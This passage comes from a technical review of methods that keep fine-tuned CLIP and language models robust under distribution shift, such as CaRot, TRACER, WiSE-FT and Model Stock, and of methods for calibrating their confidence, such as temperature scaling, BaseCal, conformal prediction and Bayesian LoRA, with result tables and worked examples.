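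When CLIP ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned on ImageNet, L2-SP made almost no difference to accuracy under distribution shift. Average accuracy on four shifted test sets was 57.1% with full fine-tuning and 57.3% with L2-SP. Self-distillation from a fixed teacher reached 59.6%, about the same as the zero-shot model (59.5%), and raised ImageNet accuracy from the zero-shot model's 68.3% to 82.1%. The comparison includes only one result for L2-SP, so a different penalty strength might have done better.

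A more basic weakness of L2-SP is that it penalises two updates of the same size equally, although the experiments with LoRA showed that such updates can have very different effects on the model's outputs. Self-distillation compares the outputs directly, but only on the training images. A student can therefore match its teacher on the training photographs and still make different predictions on sketches.

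### Continuing the pre-training objective

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain"), proposed by Goyal and colleagues in 2023, fine-tunes CLIP with its original training objective. It turns each label into a caption, such as "a photo of a dog", and trains the model to pull the embeddings of matching images and captions together and push the others apart. This changes both encoders, with no explicit limit on how far they move from the pre-trained model. The class captions then serve as the classifier, in place of an added classification head.

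In tests by Oh and colleagues, FLYP reached 59.4% on five shifted test sets, compared with 57.5% for full fine-tuning with cross-entropy. The cross-entropy model's head started from CLIP's text vectors for the classes, so it was already useful before fine-tuning. The model's robustness still fell below the zero-shot level, so a poor starting head cannot be the only cause of the loss.

For each image, FLYP treats the captions of all other images in the batch as mismatches, even those that describe the same class. In a random batch of 512 images from 1,000 equally common classes, about 131 pairs of images share a class, and the loss pushes each image in these pairs away from the other's caption, even though that caption is also correct for it. This apparently does little harm on ImageNet, but the problem would be worse with few classes. With two equally common classes, about half of the "mismatched"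 captions would be correct.

### CaRot

CaRot adds two terms to FLYP's loss. Oh and colleagues based them on a bound for two-class problems,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{OOD}} \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{ID}} + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}})} + \Delta + \text{sampling error}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared difference between the model's probabilities and those of a well-calibrated predictor, and $d$ is the number of features. $\tilde\Sigma_{\text{ID}}$ is the covariance matrix of the features after each is rescaled to variance 1. Its smallest singular value, $\sigma_{\min}$, is close to zero if some combination of features hardly varies in the training data. $\Delta$ is the lowest combined error a single predictor can achieve on the ID and OOD data. The same right-hand side also bounds the sum of the OOD squared error and a term for how sharp the predictions are.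 This suggests improving calibration on ID data and making the features less redundant.

The bound requires strong assumptions. The predictor must be a sum of separate functions of each feature, and every pair of features must follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Each feature must also have the same distribution in the ID and OOD data, so only the relations between features may change. A move from photographs to sketches would almost certainly break this last condition, because a feature that responds to colour would take different values.

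Even when the assumptions hold, the bound as stated is too loose to guarantee anything, so it is useful only as a source of ideas about what to improve. The rescaled covariance matrix has ones on its diagonal, so its singular values average 1 and the smallest is at most 1. The second term is therefore at least $d$, which is 512 for CLIP ViT-B/16, while the error on the left-hand side is at most 1.

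The researchers also tested the idea on artificial data by training 111 small networks. Those with better ID calibration and less redundant features tended to have lower OOD error. But the researchers shifted the averages of 400 of the 1,000 input features, so this test did not satisfy the assumption about matching distributions either.

CaRot's orthogonality term is $\|W_v^\top W_v - I\|^2$, where $W_v$ is the last matrix of the image encoder. It is zero when the columns of $W_v$ all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, which keeps the outputs from duplicating one another. The other term is self-distillation with a moving teacher. For a batch of images and captions, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for which caption belongs to which image. Every 500 training steps, the teacher's weights $\psi$ move towards the student's weights $\theta$:

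$$\psi \leftarrow 0.9\,\psi + 0.1\,\theta.$$

The table shows what each part contributes with CLIP ViT-B/16. The OOD figures are averages over five shifted test sets.

| Training loss | ID accuracy | ID ECE | OOD accuracy | OOD ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 81.53% | 0.088 | 57.50% | 0.219 |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 82.18% | 0.060 | 60.73% | 0.170 |
| FLYP | 82.69% | 0.064 | 59.40% | 0.184 |
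| FLYP and orthogonality | 82.51% | 0.065 | 59.51% | 0.180 |
| FLYP and distillation | 83.03% | 0.052 | 62.28% | 0.077 |
| All three (CaRot) | 83.13% | 0.047 | 62.55% | 0.079 |

Distillation accounts for most of CaRot's advantage. Adding it to FLYP raised OOD accuracy by 2.9 points and cut the OOD ECE by more than half. Adding the orthogonality term as well raised accuracy by only another 0.3 points and left the ECE about the same. Distillation also reduced the ECE much more with FLYP's loss than with cross-entropy.

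Distillation does more than replace hard labels with softer ones. The researchers also tried label smoothing, which takes the same small amount of probability from every correct answer and spreads it over the others. On ImageNet, it gave almost the same ECE as distillation (0.048 and 0.047). On the shifted sets, it did much worse, with an ECE of 0.126 and an accuracy of 59.6%, compared with CaRot's 0.079 and 62.55%. The teacher's probabilities differ from image to image, so they can show which images are hard to tell apart.

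CaRot raised accuracy on the shifted sets by four points over the zero-shot model, but it raised accuracy on ImageNet by nearly fifteen. The gap between the two therefore grew from about 10 points to about 21, so CaRot did not preserve robustness in every sense.

### A teacher that remembers the start

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues object that with a moving teacher like CaRot's, the penalty approaches zero late in training, because the student changes less and less and the teacher converges to it.

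With CaRot's settings, the teacher reflects roughly the last ten updates, or 5,000 steps, which is about two of the ten passes through ImageNet. By the end of training, the student's states from the first tenth of the run make up less than 1% of the teacher.

TRACER uses a teacher that averages the student over its whole training history. The averaging weights follow a U-shaped curve, so the start and end of training count most. When training finishes, the first and last tenths of the run each have about 20% of the weight. TRACER also replaces CaRot's single distillation loss with four, which compare the teacher's and student's features and the similarities each computes between images and captions. It drops the orthogonality term.

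The paper proves that the student converges to the best solution for the task in the directions covered by the training data, while the other directions stay unchanged. But fine-tuning without a penalty reaches the same solution. If the teacher moved halfway to the student each time, the first weight in the worked example would rise from 1.5 to 1.63, then to 1.72, and eventually reach 2. The theorem also covers CaRot's kind of teacher, so it does not explain why TRACER's would be better.

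Any lasting benefit must therefore come from stopping before the student converges. The paper proves that its teacher stays behind the student in a run of fixed length, provided the student moves steadily in one direction. But in a run of 25,000 steps, the pre-trained model has only about 0.3% of the weight, so the theorem guarantees a gap of only about 0.3% of the distance the student has moved. The measured gap between the teacher's and student's outputs did stay larger and steadier than with CaRot's kind of teacher.

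The table gives OOD accuracy and ECE for three versions of CLIP, averaged over the same five shifted test sets.

| CLIP version | Zero-shot | Full fine-tuning | CaRot | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 42.5%, 0.096 | 42.0%, 0.280 | 42.7%, 0.171 | 42.7%, 0.181 |
| ViT-B/16 | 58.4%, 0.074 | 57.5%, 0.219 | 62.6%, 0.079 | 64.1%, 0.073 |
| ViT-L/14 | 70.9%, 0.071 | 66.0%, 0.204 | 74.1%, 0.074 | 75.3%, 0.073 |

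TRACER was 1.5 points more accurate than CaRot on ViT-B/16 and 1.2 points more accurate on ViT-L/14, but no better on ResNet-50. Its ID accuracy was slightly lower than CaRot's on both ViT models. With ResNet-50, both methods roughly preserved the zero-shot model's OOD accuracy but not its calibration.

*TRACER* reports an average ECE of 0.211 for CaRot with ResNet-50, whereas the original CaRot results list 0.171. The higher figure would make TRACER the better calibrated of the two. The difference seems to come from a misprint in the original results, which list the same value, 0.3435, for both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch. Averaging the printed values gives 0.211. If the true ImageNet-Sketch figure were about 0.146, the average would be 0.171, and CaRot would be slightly better calibrated than TRACER.

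These results also don't show how much the new teacher contributes, because TRACER changes the distillation losses too. The closest test of this changed only the teacher's weighting. On ViT-B/16, OOD accuracy was 63.2% with equal weights for the whole history and 64.1% with the U-shaped weighting. Giving more weight to the start therefore seems to help, but only by about one point.

Staying closer to the pre-trained model can improve robustness, but staying too close can reduce accuracy. With a weak penalty of 0.1, TRACER had an OOD accuracy of 61.9% and an OOD ECE of 0.136. At 1.5, these improved to 64.1% and 0.068. At 10, OOD accuracy fell to 63.3% and ImageNet accuracy fell to 80.5%, while OOD ECE hardly changed.

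### Averaging the weights after training

WiSE-FT needs no penalty. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned a model as usual and then took a weighted average of its weights $\theta_1$ and the zero-shot model's weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

A mixing weight of $\alpha = 0$ gives the zero-shot model and $\alpha = 1$ the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so it runs as fast as either model.

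In the linear model above, averaging gives the same result as self-distillation from a fixed teacher. Averaging $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 1)$ equally gives $(1.5, 1)$, the self-distillation result for $\lambda = 1$. More generally, the two methods agree when $\alpha = 1/(1+\lambda)$. Averaging therefore makes it possible to try every penalty strength after a single training run.

If fine-tuning changes only a linear head, averaging the weights is also equivalent to averaging the two models' logits. Suppose the fine-tuned model's logit for class A is 4 higher than for class B, a confidence of 0.98 in A, while the zero-shot model's logit for B is 2 higher than for A. After averaging, A leads by only 1, a confidence of 0.73. Averaging therefore lowers confidence where the models disagree, which is appropriate if they tend to disagree on hard inputs.

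It is less obvious why averaging works when all the layers have changed, since averaging separately trained networks typically fails. Two such networks can perform equally well but store their features in different places. One might use its first unit to detect fur and its second to detect wheels, while the other does the reverse. In the average, both units respond partly to fur and partly to wheels, so the later layers can no longer distinguish the two features.

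A fine-tuned model starts from the pre-trained one, so each unit is likely to keep a similar role. Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high all along the straight line between the two models' weights. Earlier work had found such a path of low error between two models fine-tuned from the same starting point. Researchers had not yet explained why the path exists, or how error on the original data relates to error on shifted data along it.

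On ImageNet, WiSE-FT raised OOD accuracy by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and ID accuracy by 1.6 points. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it was also more accurate than the fine-tuned model on six other shifts, by 3.5 points on satellite images, 6.2 on wildlife photographs, about 2 on each of two new versions of CIFAR-10, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. ID accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points on these tasks.

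Oh and colleagues later applied the same averaging to several fine-tuning methods, with the same CLIP ViT-B/16 and five shifted test sets as before:

| Method | OOD accuracy alone | averaged | OOD ECE alone | averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 57.50% | 62.36% | 0.219 | 0.121 |
| LP-FT | 59.92% | 61.63% | 0.147 | 0.140 |
| FLYP | 59.40% | 63.42% | 0.184 | 0.153 |
| CaRot | 62.55% | 63.81% | 0.079 | 0.079 |

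Ordinary fine-tuning followed by averaging was almost as accurate as CaRot, and FLYP followed by averaging was more accurate than CaRot without averaging. CaRot remained much better calibrated. TRACER's accuracy of 64.1% is less than one percentage point above that of FLYP with averaging, so averaging can provide much of TRACER's accuracy gain over fine-tuning alone without a teacher.

### Choosing the mixing weight

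The best mixing weight depends on the shift, but data from the shifted distribution are usually unavailable. Wortsman and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift, because this was close to the best value in many of their experiments. They also found that small changes in fine-tuning settings could greatly affect OOD accuracy, and that ID accuracy did not identify the best settings.

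In the comparison above, Oh and colleagues describe choosing the mixing weight with the lowest ECE on ImageNet. Their figures do not quite fit this rule. The averaged version of FLYP had an ImageNet ECE of 0.077, higher than FLYP alone (0.064) and the zero-shot model (0.057). A search over all mixing weights would have selected one of those two models, so some other restriction must have affected the choice.

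No fixed value is safe for every task. Averaging makes little sense when the zero-shot model performs close to chance, as CLIP did on the tumour images. A small labelled sample from the new setting would be a more direct way to choose the value.

DaWin, a later method, chooses a separate mixing weight for each input by comparing how uncertain the two models are. This could help when some inputs are familiar and others are not. But fine-tuning tends to make models overconfident, so DaWin might favour the fine-tuned model even when that model is wrong.

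### Model soups and Model Stock

A model soup averages the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting point with different settings. Developers often train such models anyway while searching for the best learning rate, and normally discard all but one. In the "greedy" version, they add a model to the average only if doing so does not lower accuracy on held-out data. The final model takes no more compute to run than any one of the models in the average, but developers have to train all of them.

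A soup cancels some of the differences between training runs, but it does not necessarily stay close to the pre-trained model. If every run learns to rely on the same misleading cue, the averaged model will rely on it too.

Model Stock, proposed by Jang, Yun and Han in 2024, needs only two fine-tuned models and includes the pre-trained one in the average. It chooses the mixing weight from the angle between the two updates. Suppose each run moves the weights by the same useful amount plus some random drift, and that the drifts are equally large and perpendicular to each other and to the useful part. If $\theta$ is now the angle between the two updates, the point closest to the useful part alone is a fraction

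$$t = \frac{2\cos\theta}{1+\cos\theta}$$

of the way from the pre-trained weights to the average of the two fine-tuned models. If the updates are identical, $t = 1$, and the method keeps all of the change. At an angle of 60 degrees, it keeps two thirds. At 90 degrees the runs have nothing in common, and it returns to the pre-trained model.

This choice needs no validation data, but it measures only whether the two runs agree, and they could agree on a cue that fails elsewhere. In the comparison by Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, Model Stock had the highest ImageNet accuracy (84.1%) and averaged 62.4% on four shifted sets. On artistic renditions, however, it scored 71.8%, below the zero-shot model's 77.7% and TRACER's 79.3%.

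### Averaging language models that reason

In 2025, Dang, Baek and colleagues applied WiSE-FT to language models trained on worked solutions to reasoning problems, to address a loss of variety in the models' answers. During supervised fine-tuning, the chance that a single answer was right (Pass@1) rose, but the chance that at least one of many was right (Pass@k) fell.

Pass@1 can rise while the chance of success over several attempts falls, because fine-tuning may concentrate the model's successes on fewer questions. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of two questions. Its Pass@1 is 50%, and with ten attempts at each question it will almost certainly solve both. After further training, it always solves one question but solves the other only 10% of the time. Its Pass@1 is now 55%, but its average chance of solving a question in ten attempts has fallen to about 83%.

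Averaging the latest version of the model with one from early in SFT recovered nearly all of the lost Pass@k and also improved Pass@1. Reinforcement learning also reached better results with less data when it started from the averaged model. That makes sense, because reinforcement learning can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces it.

Here the average combines an early and a later stage of the same fine-tuning run, whereas the original method combines the fine-tuned model with the one before fine-tuning. By the early stage, the model has already learned to write solutions in the required form. The result shows that averaging can preserve variety in answers to reasoning problems, but not that it preserves accuracy on unrelated tasks.

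### Leaving the parent model unchanged

Another approach leaves the parent model's weights unchanged and uses the fine-tuned model's output only as extra information for the parent. In a version from October 2026, the parent receives the tuned model's answer as context along with the question. It can then use what the tuned model learned about the task, and still use its own abilities to check or reject the answer.

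Unlike weight averaging, this approach combines the two models' knowledge through text, so they do not need the same architecture or a low-loss path between their weights. It also fits Lampinen and Chaudhry's finding that models often generalise more flexibly from information in a prompt than from fine-tuning on it.

However, even with its weights unchanged, the parent may copy a confident mistake from the tuned model, particularly on specialised questions where it cannot check the answer. Putting the tuned model's answer in the user's turn might make the parent more likely to check it, since models tend to accept answers in the assistant's turn more readily, as described earlier.

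A simpler alternative is to send questions about the fine-tuning task to the tuned model and everything else to the parent. This preserves the parent's other abilities, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar examples of the task, which still go to the tuned model.

### What the methods cost and where they fail

The methods place their costs at different stages:

| Method | Extra cost in training | Extra cost in use |
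|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | A copy of the original weights | None |
| FLYP | Training the text encoder too | None |
| CaRot, TRACER | A teacher that also processes every batch | None |
| WiSE-FT | None, apart from testing mixing weights | None |
| Model soup | Several fine-tuning runs | None |
| Model Stock | A second fine-tuning run | None |
| Tuned answer as context | None beyond fine-tuning | Two models and a longer prompt |

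On one H100 processor, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues measured about 16 minutes per pass through ImageNet for full fine-tuning, 22 for TRACER and 29 for CaRot. They attribute CaRot's extra time to its orthogonality term. That seems unlikely, because computing the term for this model takes about 200 million multiplications per batch, far fewer than the network needs to process a single image. The difference may come from how the researchers implemented the two methods.

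WiSE-FT is therefore a good first method to try because it takes the least compute, but it requires two working versions of the same classifier. CLIP's text encoder provides one, the zero-shot classifier. If a task needs a new head, that head has to be trained before averaging, for example by linear probing. A very large learning rate could also move the fine-tuned model so far that loss no longer stays low along the path between the two models.

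A penalty that compares weights or features needs no second classifier, but changing its strength requires another training run. Penalties are most worthwhile when calibration matters, because CaRot and TRACER came close to the zero-shot model's OOD calibration on the two ViT models, while averaging ordinary fine-tuned models did not.

None of these methods can supply knowledge that both the pre-trained model and the fine-tuning data lack. If the pre-trained model cannot recognise tumours, staying close to it preserves its mistakes. If it already relies on a misleading cue that also predicts the label in the fine-tuning data, such as a chest drain, the penalty preserves that reliance. In that case, retraining the head on balanced data, as described earlier, would help more.

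## How can an adapted model's confidence be made trustworthy?

Developers can correct a model's confidence after training, without changing its weights, or change the training to make its confidence more accurate. A simple correction fitted to a few hundred labelled examples can remove most of the error in its confidence on ID data, but can fail completely on shifted data. Some methods do better on shifted data without new labels, but they usually still leave the model overconfident.

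### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}.$$

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 at $T = 1$. At $T = 2$ they give 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The order of the classes is the same, so the prediction and the accuracy don't change.

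Temperature scaling uses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples held out from training. This works well on in-distribution data. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that temperature scaling reduced an image classifier's expected calibration error from 0.045 to 0.012 on CIFAR-10.

A temperature fitted on ID data can be wrong elsewhere because the right value depends on accuracy. Suppose a two-class model's chosen class always leads by 6 logits, which gives a confidence of 0.998, but the model is right only 90% of the time. A temperature of 2.7 reduces the lead to 2.2 and the confidence to 0.90. On shifted data, the original lead falls to 4 and accuracy to 60%. The same temperature now gives a confidence of 0.81, which is better than the uncorrected 0.98, but matching the accuracy would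 take a temperature of about 10, which can't be determined from the ID data alone.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, found this pattern in image classifiers trained from scratch. They distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE under mild distortion and a much higher one under strong distortion, but still did better than no correction.

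In another test, temperature scaling made no useful difference. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on 16 frozen image encoders to classify satellite and aerial photographs. They fitted temperatures on 400 clean images per dataset and added synthetic cloud to the test images. At the middle of five severity levels, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%. For encoders pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, ECE was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. For encoders pre-trained on everyday photographs, ECE was 0.241 without scaling and 0.251 with it.

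The likely reason is that these heads were already well calibrated on clean images, with an average ECE below 0.04. The best temperature for those images must have been close to 1, so applying it changed the model's confidence very little. The networks in the 2019 study were presumably more overconfident to begin with, and correcting this on clean images also helped on distorted ones.

Temperatures fitted for language models can also transfer poorly between datasets. When Tan and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and used it on another, expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.089 higher on average than when they fitted and used it on the same set. No single temperature suited all the sets because the model's accuracy differed between them.

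Labelled examples from the new setting solve this problem, but it may be better to use them for retraining. *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (2026) tested classifiers that detect signs of mental illness in social media posts. Recalibrating them took 625 labelled posts for Reddit and 286 for Twitter. Retraining on labelled posts from the new platform restored much more of the models' ability to tell the classes apart, which temperature scaling cannot improve.

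With a second model as a reference, one can also choose a temperature without labels. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adjusts the temperature of underconfident general-purpose models until their probabilities on the unlabelled test data resemble those of another model. The result can only be as good as that reference, which tends to be somewhat overconfident under shift. For language models, the base model may be a better reference.

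### BaseCal: correcting a tuned model with its base model

In January 2026, Tan and colleagues proposed BaseCal, which lets the tuned model write the answer but takes the confidence from the better-calibrated base model.

In the first version, BaseCal-ReEval, the base model reads the question $x$ and the tuned model's answer, whose tokens are $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to those tokens:

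$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} P_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The second version, BaseCal-Proj, avoids running the base model on every answer. It trains a linear map from the tuned model's final features to the base model's for the same text. The base model's output layer then converts the mapped features into token probabilities. Training the map requires questions but not their correct answers.

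The table gives ECE averaged over three post-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters. Only the method in the temperature column, included for comparison, uses labels.

| Questions | Tuned model's token probabilities | Stated confidence | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 0.047 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.315 | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.084 |
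| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.336 | 0.195 | 0.181 | 0.078 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.379 | 0.320 | 0.277 | 0.082 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.184 | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.143 |

BaseCal-ReEval cut the average ECE from 0.370 to 0.164. The remaining error is small on TriviaQA and MMLU, but it is still above 0.25 on Natural Questions and SQuAD, which is too high for anyone who needs to act on the model's confidence. Temperature scaling with labels had a lower ECE than BaseCal-ReEval in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

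Averaging the token probabilities may cause some of the remaining error. Once an answer has begun, the rest is often easy to predict. If the base model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.2 and each of the next three tokens 0.98, the average is 0.79, although the model is very unsure which name is right.

BaseCal-Proj transfers to new questions better than temperature scaling does. With Llama 3.1 8B, training its map on one question set and using it on another left ECE practically unchanged on average, whereas transferring a temperature raised ECE. BaseCal also worked after each stage of Olmo2's post-training and on larger models. BaseCal-ReEval reduced the ECE of Qwen2.5 72B on TriviaQA from 0.209 to 0.044.

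Tan and colleagues also report that answers above any given confidence threshold were more often correct with BaseCal-Proj. This doesn't show that BaseCal-Proj ranks answers better, because BaseCal lowers most confidences. Fewer answers then pass the same threshold, and this stricter selection would be more accurate even if the order of the answers stayed the same.

BaseCal requires the base model, or at least its output layer and the features needed to train the map. Developers of most proprietary models do not release these, so BaseCal cannot be used with those models. Users can still present an answer as their own before asking the model for its confidence, as described earlier. Tan and colleagues tested mainly short factual answers, so it is unclear how well BaseCal works for long texts or extended reasoning.

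### Conformal prediction: a set of labels with a guarantee

Conformal prediction outputs a set of possible labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. It needs only the model's outputs and some labelled examples. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, works as follows with 99 examples:

1. Set aside 99 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. For each, compute the score $s_i = 1 - p(y_i \mid x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the true label a low probability.
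3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold $q$.
4. For a new case, include every label whose own score, $1 - p(y \mid x)$, is at most $q$.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. Probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 give a set with one label, and 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10 give a set with two.

The number 90 comes from counting. Put the new case's true label with the 99 calibration cases, and there are 100 scores. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100, and in that case the set contains the true label. For $n$ calibration cases and an error rate $\alpha$, one takes the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the guarantee is

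$$P(y \in C(x)) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $C(x)$ is the set.

This holds for any model, however badly calibrated. But a poor model produces larger sets, and a set that contains every label is uninformative even though it is always right.

The guarantee is only an average. If 90% of patients are easy cases whose sets contain the right diagnosis 95% of the time, the overall rate can still be 90% when the other patients' sets contain it only 45% of the time. Sets with a single label may also be right less than 90% of the time. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration samples. With any one sample of 99, the true rate typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

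Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. If a new hospital's scanner makes the model give low probabilities to true labels more often, more than 10% of the true labels will fall below the threshold.

Weighted conformal prediction can restore the guarantee under covariate shift, where only the distribution of inputs changes. Each calibration case gets a weight $w(x) = p_{\text{new}}(x)/p_{\text{old}}(x)$, which says how much more common such inputs are in the new setting. The threshold is then the smallest $q$ for which

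$$\frac{\sum_{i:\, s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x_{\text{new}})} \ge 0.9.$$

With equal weights, the threshold is again the 90th of the 99 scores. If each calibration case has weight 1 and the new case has a weight above 11, no threshold reaches 0.9 and the set has to include every label. This happens when cases like the new one are very rare in the calibration data.

In practice, one has to estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled inputs from both settings, and errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee. Weights based on the inputs cannot correct for a change in the relation between inputs and labels, as when a chest drain predicts disease at only one hospital.

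### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained models. If three models assign probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 to a class, the average is 0.75. Confidence stays high where the models agree. The ensemble's log loss is never higher than the average log loss of the individual models, even on shifted data.

In the tests by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks had the lowest ECE under strong distortion, and the highest accuracy. Ensembles of five gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters in each layer did no better than the ordinary one under medium or strong distortion, so the gain did not come from size alone.

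Those networks started from different random weights. Fine-tuned models usually share a starting point, which may make their ensembles less useful under shift. In the linear model of the earlier sections, models that start from the same weights agree completely in directions that the training data never cover, even when they are all wrong. New heads with different random weights restore some disagreement.

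The satellite experiments suggest that models can disagree very little when only their heads differ. Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear heads on the same frozen features. Averaging them helped somewhat under medium cloud but left large errors. For one encoder, Prithvi, averaging lowered ECE by 0.026 at medium severity and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. The loss for a linear head has essentially one minimum, so heads trained from different seeds end up similar, which makes this a weak test of ensembles in general.

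The compute needed for both training and inference grows in proportion to the number of models. With LoRA, the models can at least share one copy of the frozen weights. A model soup takes less compute to run because it is a single network, but it no longer shows where the separate models disagreed.

### Bayesian LoRA

Bayesian LoRA estimates the uncertainty from a single fine-tuning run. It treats the trained adapter weights $\hat\theta$ as the centre of a Gaussian distribution, and averages predictions over that distribution:

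$$\theta \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, H^{-1}), \qquad p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, \theta_s).$$

Here $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_S$ are random draws of the adapter weights. The matrix $H$ measures how sharply the training loss curves around $\hat\theta$, plus a constant that keeps the weights from varying without limit. The Gaussian, called a Laplace approximation, is narrow where the loss curves sharply, because the training data determine the weights closely there, and wide where the loss is flat, because many weights would fit equally well.

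The effect resembles a separate temperature for each input. With two classes, if the margin has mean $m$ and variance $v$ over the draws, the averaged probability is about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}}.$$

For a margin of 3, the uncorrected confidence is 0.95. The correction lowers this to 0.93 for a familiar input with a variance of 1, and to 0.79 for an unfamiliar one with a variance of 10. A single temperature for the whole dataset would give both inputs the same confidence.

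LoRA makes this more practical because it leaves far fewer weights to consider. Even so, the full matrix $H$ for 65,536 adapter weights would have more than four billion entries, so practical versions approximate it. Prediction takes either several passes with different weights or an extra calculation with gradients. The method ignores uncertainty about the frozen weights and about solutions far from the one that training found.

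A related experiment gives an idea of how much a Laplace approximation can achieve. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, applied it to only the last layer of small image transformers and compared it with temperature scaling on ID data:

| Method | CIFAR-10: ECE | CIFAR-10: log loss | CIFAR-100: ECE | CIFAR-100: log loss |
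|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.125 | 1.09 | 0.307 | 3.27 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.092 | 0.66 | 0.171 | 2.16 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.082 | 0.61 | 0.185 | 2.09 |

The two corrections did about equally well, so the extra computation brought little benefit here. The Laplace version may have an advantage on unfamiliar inputs. When the CIFAR-10 model had to distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in three other datasets, the Laplace version raised the AUROC by 1 to 2.5 points, but for two of the three datasets this gain was smaller than the spread between runs.

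Lehmann and colleagues tried another Bayesian head, a Gaussian process, which produces a distribution over functions instead of a single function. At similar accuracy, it roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. A higher temperature would also lower confidence on both clean and cloudy images, so these results do not show that the head detected unfamiliar images.

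### Loss functions that limit confidence

Several alternatives to ordinary cross-entropy reduce the pressure towards ever larger logits.

With a label smoothing factor of 0.05 and four answer options, the target is 0.9625 for the correct answer and 0.0125 for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the correct answer's logit is 4.3 higher than each of the others, and a larger gap increases the loss.

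Focal loss multiplies the usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$ and $p = 0.9$, the factor is 0.01, so examples the model already classifies correctly with high confidence have little influence on training. Mixup trains the model on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Evidential methods train the model to output an amount of evidence for each class, so that little evidence leads to low confidence.

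Label smoothing treats easy and hard examples alike. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (October 2026), Xie, Tang and colleagues proposed setting the target for each example separately. They had noticed that calibration is often best early in training. Between an early and a later stage of training on SciQ, a dataset of science questions, Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 93.4%, while its ECE rose from 0.028 to 0.063.

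Their method, EUA-Cal, keeps a copy of the early model as an anchor and adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p^{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p).$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the current model's probabilities $p$ are from a reference. The first reference, $p^{\text{early}}$, is the early model's prediction for the same example. The second, $q$, is computed from the early model's features. Each class is represented by the average features of its training examples, with more weight on those that the early model classified confidently. $q$ assigns a high probability to a class when the example's features are close to that class's average, and splits the probability between two classes when the features lie between their averages.

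Since all three terms are forms of cross-entropy, the loss is the same, up to a constant factor and an added constant, as ordinary cross-entropy with the target

$$\frac{y + \alpha\, p^{\text{early}} + \beta\, q}{1 + \alpha + \beta},$$

where $y$ is the original label. Take $\alpha = \beta = 0.2$, within the recommended range. If the two references give the correct label 0.7 and 0.6, the new target is 0.90. If they give 0.98 and 0.95, it is 0.99. EUA-Cal is therefore label smoothing with more smoothing for examples that the early model found hard.

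It also resembles self-distillation, which CaRot and TRACER use with teacher models that change during training. On two of the language datasets, the best anchor was the pre-trained Llama model before any fine-tuning.

To test calibration under distribution shift, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B with LoRA on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They then tested the model on ARC-Challenge, which has harder questions, and on CommonsenseQA, which has questions about everyday situations.

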